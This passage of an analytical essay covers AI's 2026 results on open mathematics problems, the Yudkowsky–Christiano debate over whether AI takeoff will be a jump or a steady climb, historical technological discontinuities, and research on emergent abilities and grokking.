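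Claude's proof combines two recent lines of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof sets up a quadratic form, an algebraic expression in which zeros on the line contribute a positive part and zeros off the line contribute a negative part. Claude used the primes to calculate certain averages, and an inequality relating the size of the form to these averages gives the new bound. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician studied the proof, and two outside experts examined it at short notice. Claude and another employee also produced a version that Lean could check.

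Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the problem no closer to a solution than it had been the week before. A single zero off the line would make the hypothesis false, so a bound of 67.2% does not mean that a proof is two-thirds complete.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The *Navier–Stokes equations* describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that does not. A smooth outside force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer and thinner, and its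 speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

The official problem allows an outside force, so this counts as a solution. But most experts state the problem without the force, because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow can break down. OpenAI's proof leaves the unforced case open.

Human mathematicians contributed much more here than they had in May. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to construct such breakdowns by stacking infinitely many layers of smooth flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result did not solve the official problem. AI supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes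 of the story.

OpenAI's staff also steered the work. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and set agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

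The Navier–Stokes effort generated about 130 billion output tokens, about 4,000 times as many as Claude's work on the zeta function. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had spent about a year on the same approach with help from several companies' models, and solved a different version of the frictionless problem. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from his work with its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, although it cannot rule out that anonymised usage data helped to improve its models. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

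### From 722 manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. Zvi (2026) reports that a single internal model produced them, mostly from one prompt per problem, with an average of three hours' worth of compute for each solution found. This made it harder to believe, as one still could after September, that AI needed millions of dollars and careful steering to solve a famous problem. OpenAI instructed the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them.

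One of the results concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The amount of calculation grows roughly as a power of the table's width, and the model lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width then multiplies the amount of calculation by 4.8 instead of 5.2. The method has no practical use yet because it is not faster for tables of a realistic size.

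The model also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that a strip of fixed width contains no zeros. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner further up the plane. This was one of the few results that took more than one prompt. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He also said that the proof uses many things that people had toyed with but had not managed to put together.

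The checking was uneven. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day using several proof checkers. Alpöge and Claude also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions and which Keating considers vastly more important.

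Nobody outside Anthropic has a readable version. Claude's explanation runs to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it because he thought it was unreadable. It is also unclear how much of the work was his. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests he contributed more at the beginning.

The length of the code is a poor measure of how deep the ideas are. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean for a theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. A formal proof has to include any background that nobody has formalised before, and Claude may also write more than it needs to.

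### A steady climb or a new kind of ability?

Solving well-known open problems is a qualitative leap in the sense used here, because models could hardly do it in January and by October one had made progress on hundreds of these problems. It is less clear whether their underlying mathematical ability rose any faster than before.

Steady improvement could easily produce a record like this one. An incomplete proof of a famous conjecture does not count, so a model can get closer to a proof for years without producing a recognized result. The October results also came out on a single day, although some of the problems may have been solvable earlier. Zvi quotes a researcher whose agents had already solved several of them with publicly available models. Spending also rose, so some of the apparent improvement in mathematics comes from more attempts.

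Broader measures are also consistent with a steady climb. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported a record score of 170 for GPT-6 Astra on the mathematics version of its index, compared with 166 on the general version at the time. At 14 points a year, that puts mathematics three or four months ahead. There were also smaller advances along the way. Mathematicians had recently proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 240, down from 246, and Astra helped reduce that bound to 186.

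As with FrontierMath, the size of the jump on the open problems depends on the starting point. If an early 2026 model could have solved 1% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the rise to 9% is a gain of 2.3 log-odds units, which is within the range for FrontierMath over the same period. If the earlier model could have solved only one problem in 10,000, the gain is 6.9 units, which would be enormous. I know of no test of an earlier model on the same list. Epoch AI has started a better record for future comparisons, with 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, a fixed budget for each attempt, and a Lean check of every proof.

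Ordinary mathematicians noticed a change. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Growth that fast suggests models became good enough to be useful during those months, but it could also reflect fashion or a greater willingness to admit to using AI.

The argument that AI has gained a new kind of ability depends on the quality of its ideas. The complaint on Epoch AI's podcast was that models had no good ideas about deep problems, and more reliable arithmetic would not fix that. The unit distance proof did contain a surprising idea, but mathematicians have mostly found known tools in new combinations in the 2026 AI proofs they have been able to examine. A model that has read nearly everything and can try hundreds of approaches might produce such proofs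 by steadily improving at things earlier models already did.

Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the October result. Many researchers had assumed that any proof of the hypothesis would need new theory. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

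I lean towards the steady climb as the explanation for everything up to October, with faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. I don't think anyone can yet say which explanation fits the Riemann proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. If it is correct, a person proved the same theorem at about the same time, so proving it did not require a kind of thinking that only AI has.

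## Should general reasoning be expected to jump or to climb?

The record fits a steady climb fairly well, but it can't show whether the next advance will be a jump. People who try to answer that question rely on general arguments about intelligence and technology, most of which predate ChatGPT.

The best-known dispute is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects jumps, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI who expects a climb. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2008 that progress would be gradual. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the question in a long online chat, starting from an essay Christiano wrote in 2018.

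Their subject was *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly as capable as people to far more capable. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or 4%. The arguments also apply to smaller advances, because they mostly concern whether a small improvement in a mind leads to a small improvement in what it can do.

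### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have the same main parts. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that humans have no special brain region for engineering. The main difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Yet humans have travelled to the moon, and chimpanzees have not made even partial progress towards doing so.

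Evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains can also design nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind can sometimes add many abilities at once. If evolution could produce such a change by chance, AI developers could produce one too.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. Progress on survival and reproduction may have been smooth, but a trait that isn't being optimised can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so if an easy change makes a model much more general, they will probably adopt it early, while their models are still weak. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and less to being individually clever.

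Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently from brains, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress without explaining why better designs should produce it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also criticises the lack of scrutiny given to such an influential reply. A commenter on it defends Christiano by asking whether people would overlook the kind of simple, powerful changes that evolution missed. Evolution could not favour culture until culture helped animals to reproduce, whereas a developer can work towards a future benefit.

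What changed in human brains also matters, and Yudkowsky's accounts of it differ. The book's website emphasises brain size. In *New report*, which announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he attributes most of the difference between modern humans and the early hominid *Australopithecus* to better "software". In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that modelling other minds led to self-modelling, then to language, then to politics.

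If brain size was the main cause, AI developers have already repeated the experiment several times. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, equal to five or six successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The models improved enormously, but in several stages, with useful models along the way. Parameters are not neurons, and the next step could still be different. If the main cause was better software or a chain of changes, the history of making models larger is much weaker evidence about when a jump might come.

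### The last missing part

General intelligence might also need several parts that all have to work. In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He thought human evolution was only weak evidence for this, because chimpanzees and humans separated long enough ago for many changes to build up. The book's website suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as parts AI may still lack.

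Suppose a job requires five abilities. A model has four that each work 95% of the time, but its memory works only 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes 8% of its jobs:

0.95⁴ × 0.10 = 0.08

If the system's memory worked 95% of the time, its success rate would rise to 77%. But if the memory improves gradually, the success rate does too, reaching 41% when the memory works half the time. So a missing part causes a jump only if it arrives suddenly, or if a poor version of it is useless.

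The software that let GPT-6 Astra keep its hidden reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3 had a similar effect, though Astra was already far ahead of earlier models without it.

Yudkowsky's example was a neural network that doesn't work until someone tells its builder about batch normalisation, a technique that makes training more stable. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but doubted that it happens to the best systems, because their builders have already tried the easy improvements.

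People can often supply a missing part. AI Impacts gives the example of drivers, who already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not suddenly be better at finding their way. But a driver cannot gain a computer's reaction speed this way. Similarly, if an AI system works quickly and people check its work slowly, a model that no longer needs checking might finish jobs many times faster, even if it is only slightly more accurate than the previous one.

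### More is different

The Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt makes a broader argument that does not depend on brains. He begins *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) with the 1972 essay "More Is Different", in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can produce something of a different and unexpected kind. In a follow-up essay, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022), he predicts that AI systems will often gain abilities that nobody intended, just because developers make them larger.

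Nuclear fission, one of Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons, shows how a threshold works. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, a chain that starts with one neutron dies out, after producing this many in total:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.999, the total is 1,000. At k = 1.001, the average number of neutrons per generation keeps growing and reaches about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. The atoms behave the same way in both cases, and the difference comes from adding a little more uranium.

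But someone who knew the formula would have had plenty of warning. The total is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, so it rises steeply before the reaction becomes self-sustaining. AI researchers have no comparable formula for general reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on their website that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close current models are to them.

Steinhardt's argument is also about qualitative leaps, which don't require a discontinuity. Water turns to ice at the same temperature however slowly it cools. He gives a good reason to expect surprising abilities from larger models, but not to expect those models to arrive ahead of schedule or to improve at everything at the same time. Experiments can address the separate question of whether the sudden abilities that researchers have reported are real or come from the way tests are scored.

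### AI that improves AI

The argument that most troubles people is that better AI can help build better AI, which can then help even more. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion".

*Hard Takeoff* compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If people improve AI at a constant rate m, its ability y grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the AI's own ability, growth is exponential:

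dy/dt = my, so y = e^(mt)

Yudkowsky thinks steady exponential growth is unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He thinks each improvement will probably lead either to too little further improvement to keep the process going, or to so much that growth becomes explosive.

A slightly more general equation shows both the strength and the weakness of this:

dy/dt = m·y^r

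If r is less than 1, growth gradually falls behind an exponential, and if r is more than 1, y becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose AI's ability starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would double it every year.

| Value of r | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 20 | 194 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 70 | about 135,000 |

Yudkowsky is right that r would have to equal exactly 1 for growth to stay exponential forever. But values close to 1 give similar results for several years, and the r = 1.1 line rises without a jump until it becomes infinite after about 14 years. Someone measuring AI after one year could hardly tell the three cases apart. Real growth would also run into limits on chips, electricity and time for experiments, which the equation leaves out.

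Christiano accepts the feedback loop but expects it to build up gradually. He argues that before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it. Once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Those intervals add up to only a year, so his version also ends in something like an explosion, but people would see AI research speeding up beforehand.

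Yudkowsky thinks the mediocre stage could be extremely short. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to building AI, which is almost no time in evolutionary terms. He suggests the equivalent stage for AI could last a month or even an hour.

AI Impacts is sceptical that the loop will be so powerful, because positive feedback is common and rarely takes over. In a related objection, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that leading defenders of rapid self-improvement have not given enough support for their assumptions about growth. AI has since begun to help with AI research, so measurement can now help determine how strong the loop is.

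### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano's positive case for a climb is mostly economic. If an AI system is worth an enormous amount of money, a slightly worse one is probably worth a lot too, and somebody will build it first. He argues that anyone able to raise enough money to build an AI that could take over the world could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to build a weaker one that could still transform the world.

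This depends on many people trying. Christiano thinks that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, was ahead of the trend because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had held the record. Even so, he estimates that the jump equaled only a few years of progress. He expects companies to invest so heavily in AI that no small group could make a similar jump.

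Yudkowsky gave examples from other industries of successes that had no comparable earlier version. No company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas had a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin had a tenth of its transactions. In his view, the important advance often happens slightly outside the area where most of the money is going. Many companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with similar computing power was building a system like it.

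If developers invest heavily in an advance, performance might jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump, but the first such gun would be so much more expensive that its value for money might not.

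The AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which took a lot of compute, fits this quite well. OpenAI's October results fit less well because the model used far less compute per solution, though training it may have been expensive.

A steady climb could also come from averaging many separate improvements. AI systems improve through advances in areas such as data, chips, algorithms and training methods, and faster progress in one may offset a delay in another. If an average of N equally important improvements succeed each year, independently of one another, the yearly total typically varies by about 1/√N of its average. That is about 50% for four improvements a year and 10% for a hundred.

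The averaging fails if one improvement contributes as much as all the others combined, or if many of them depend on the same missing part. So this argument partly assumes what Yudkowsky disputes. It works much better for an index of dozens of tests than for a single ability.

### What happened with past technologies

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a large discontinuity around the time AI reaches human level, and none convinced it. Several would also apply to technologies that did not jump. For example, one argument is that developers can run many copies of an AI as soon as they have built one, but that is true of all software, and new programs usually replace slightly worse ones that were already copied as widely. Another is that a jump will come when AI overtakes people, but people differ in skill, and AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks.

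AI Impacts still calls the question open, and it wrote that review when it had verified only about five discontinuities in past technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had grown by 2020 to cover 38 trends in about 21 areas.

The researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly, using their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. They chose measures with usable historical data, such as the height of the tallest building, and compared each new data point with the past trend. They then judged whether any jump was *robust*, meaning it clearly departed from any reasonable continuation of the trend. Sixty-three events produced a discontinuity equal to at least ten years of progress at the past rate, and ten of them produced a robust one of more than a century.

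| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of pyramids |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
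| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Range mattered more than accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | New design theory, busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge budget, a threshold |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Flying that far requires great speed |
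| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | A new class of materials |

Some of these jumps had little to do with sudden technical progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concludes that it existed mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. The ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

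The transatlantic flight is probably the best historical example of a missing part, which in this case was range. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest ocean liners didn't average until 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But planes kept getting faster before they had the range, so by the time they could cross in 1919, they were centuries ahead. An AI system could similarly become fast, cheap and knowledgeable before it is reliable enough to do a whole job alone.

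Grace thinks an attentive observer could have predicted the missile's jump. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and a missile had to fly far faster than any plane of the time to cross an ocean. But many famous inventions produced no clear discontinuity. Penicillin did not cause a discontinuity in syphilis deaths, and the printing press mostly changed the growth rate of book production.

### Does the historical rate apply to AI?

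On average, each trend had a robust discontinuity, worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate, about once every thousand years. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress, and 32% of the trends had at least one. The researchers treat these figures as a loose upper bound because they looked for jumpy trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* surveys 50 technologies and counts 12 with a big discontinuity. It makes a rough guess that closer study would confirm large, robust discontinuities in about four of the 50 (8%), and says even this may be too high.

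None of this converts easily into a probability for AI. At one discontinuity per thousand years, the chance in a given year is 0.1%. But if an AI index gets ten new data points a year and each has a 1.4% chance of being a discontinuity, the yearly chance is about 13%. The same historical study therefore gives answers that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on whether the rate for AI is counted per year or per new model.

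Measuring jumps in years of progress causes another problem. Before nuclear weapons, the power of explosives by weight increased about fourfold in a thousand years. At that rate, a century of progress is an improvement of only 15%. In a field as fast as AI, a century of progress would be vastly larger, so the low rate of hundred-year jumps is weak evidence about the chance of a two-year one.

In the study, the 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance had only two in total, neither of them large. If AI is similar, sudden rises should be more common on particular tests than on a broad index. That matches 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply and the broad index stayed within several months of its trend. But six trends is a small sample, and a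 benchmark is not quite comparable to a feature like a ship's size.

The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more. Both concern single skills, and neither could show what happens when AI starts doing AI research. No past technology could help invent its successor as much as AI could, so the historical rate cannot rule out Yudkowsky's main concern.

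The link between jumps and the rate of progress may matter more. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, after the superconductor discoveries of the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. She describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a surprising model would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

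### Where the two sides expect the same thing

Yudkowsky accepts that AI will usually improve gradually in some respect, but he thinks its consequences can still jump. Christiano accepts that progress will eventually be extremely fast, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even his gradual version of takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

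Continuous progress can still be frightening. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but steep. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about the period just before the most powerful systems. Christiano expects earlier systems to have done almost the same things, but less well, and an industry worth trillions of dollars to have grown up around them. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system could be an unusual prototype with no such predecessor. He also expects regulation and slow institutions to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so ordinary economic growth would not be evidence against his view.

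This makes their views hard to test in advance. They discussed a bet on Codex, the programming model that OpenAI released in 2021. Christiano suggested that its income might start below 10 million dollars a year and then double every year. Five years of stagnation would not have surprised Yudkowsky very much, and neither would a massive leap within two years. Christiano objected that someone who allows for nearly anything should not claim credit when something surprising happens.

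He has a point. Suppose the chance of smooth progress in any given year is 80% on Christiano's view and 50% on Yudkowsky's. Each smooth year then multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 1.6, and five in a row multiply them by about 10. But if Yudkowsky expects progress to look equally smooth until the last part arrives, those five years do not change the odds. The two did later give different probabilities that an AI would win olympiad gold, but that disagreement tests only how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

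The open problems of 2026 are a better test of whether worse versions come first. Weaker successes, such as the unit distance result, came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Christiano would predict. But he expected weaker versions to arrive years earlier, and these arrived only six months earlier.

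## Are sudden abilities real, or produced by the way they are scored?

Researchers can test part of the dispute about jumps by comparing language models of many sizes and checking whether abilities appear suddenly as the models get larger. In 2022, a group mostly from Google reported dozens of abilities that seemed to appear this way.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' scores. This became the usual definition.

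One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. It comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, even though their training compute varied enormously. The score jumped with the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

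In another test, Word in Context, the model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, such as "bank" in one about money and one about a river. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying a different one. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. PaLM scored above chance.

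However, the size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data.

### How scoring can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps probably came from the scoring. They relied on the same arithmetic that makes small errors compound over an agent's long job.

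Suppose an answer takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the first two steps are both right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

probability that the whole answer is right = pⁿ

The average number of mistakes is n(1 − p). For an answer with a hundred steps, these two measures give very different impressions of the same model:

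| Chance of getting each step right | Average mistakes | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model makes fewer mistakes in each row than in the one before, but someone who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement until the third. The same pattern can appear with shorter answers if the model starts out worse. With five digits to get right, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the score from 0.2% to 8% to 59%.

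Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they marked the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, the models improved smoothly with size.

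A short test can also make a weak model look incapable. A model that is right 0.6% of the time has a 74% chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 scored above chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

They also found that at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only for choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question.

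Multiple-choice grades can also jump, even though each question has only one step. Suppose that, as a model gets larger, the probability it gives to the correct one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51. Its grade goes from 0 to 0 to 1, because only the largest model gives the correct option the higher probability. The *Brier score*, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves gradually from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

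This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. If the model's probabilities on hundreds of questions passed the halfway mark at different model sizes, the average grade would rise gradually. For the grade to jump, many of them have to pass it at about the same size. Learning to answer in the required format could cause this, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the reason for sudden gains on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

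Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to reconstruct images, and the error shrank steadily as the networks got larger. But when they counted an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear all at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the reported examples of emergent abilities in language models were probably a product of the analysis, though they did not claim that such abilities are impossible. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

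### When only the whole answer counts

In his blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that many of the jumps disappear under a different metric, but he does not think this makes them all illusions. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle.

Suppose the average height of her jumps rises by 5 centimetres a month, and individual jumps typically vary by about 4 centimetres. When her average is 90 centimetres, she clears the hurdle less than 1% of the time. Two months later she clears it half the time, and two months after that, 99% of the time. Her jumping has improved steadily, but she can now get over a hurdle that used to stop her.

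Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, especially reasoning tasks, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. How much a wrong step matters depends on whether someone can repair a nearly correct answer. A mathematician may be happy with a proof that has one small gap, but a company that wants to run a process without staff needs every step to work.

Smooth metrics can even make progress look less important than it is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out how long a task can be before a model's chance of finishing it falls to 50%. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 gives:

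n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 3 steps without error. At 95% accuracy per step, the same odds apply to a task of about 14 steps, at 99% to one of 69, and at 99.9% to one of 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete at those odds ten times as long. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes, so a model that checks its work can do better.

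Barak's other reply, about prediction, is that Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth curves after other people had found the jumps. To forecast with pⁿ, someone needs to know how many steps are critical and how fast the error rate per step is falling. Small mistakes about either can make the forecast very inaccurate. Suppose the error rate per step halves whenever compute increases tenfold. If a forecaster expects a task to have 100 critical steps and it has 200, the model needs ten times the forecast compute for an even chance of completing the task.

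For a task that no model has done, nobody may know the steps. Wei and colleagues had already run into this problem. On six BIG-bench tasks, they measured the models' *loss*, which is log-perplexity calculated on the correct answers. The loss improved even while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not tell from it when the scores would start to rise. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) likewise contrasts the well-established trends in pretraining loss with much less conclusive results for particular abilities. Some researchers therefore look for thresholds in the loss itself, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes.

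### Networks that change abruptly while training

Some changes are sudden even when researchers use a continuous measure such as loss, unlike the cases so far, where both sides could agree that the underlying improvement was smooth. The clearest examples happen while a single network trains, rather than between models of different sizes.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to do division modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. Each network was trained on half of the possible problems and tested on the rest. It got almost all of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but showed hardly any ability to solve the others until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000, it got nearly all of those right too. The researchers called this late, sudden improvement *grokking*.

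Changing the metric does not turn grokking into steady improvement. The loss on the unseen problems rose from step 100 to about step 100,000, and only then fell. Anyone who extended the curve before it fell would have expected the network to keep getting worse.

Yet progress inside the network was gradual. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network that had learned addition modulo 113 computed its answers. It represented each number as an angle and added numbers by combining rotations, much as a clock hand moves forward. It did this at five frequencies, like five clocks whose hands turn at different speeds.

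Once they knew this, the researchers could measure how well the network did with only those five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily long before the test score jumped. The network first memorised its training problems, then gradually built the rotation mechanism alongside the memorised answers. Training also included *weight decay*, a constant pressure towards smaller internal numbers, which eventually removed the memorised answers. The test score jumped only during this removal, after the network had learned the general method.

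Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to know what to measure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive such progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots of the network. Grokking therefore gives no easy way to recognise a mechanism that nobody has seen before.

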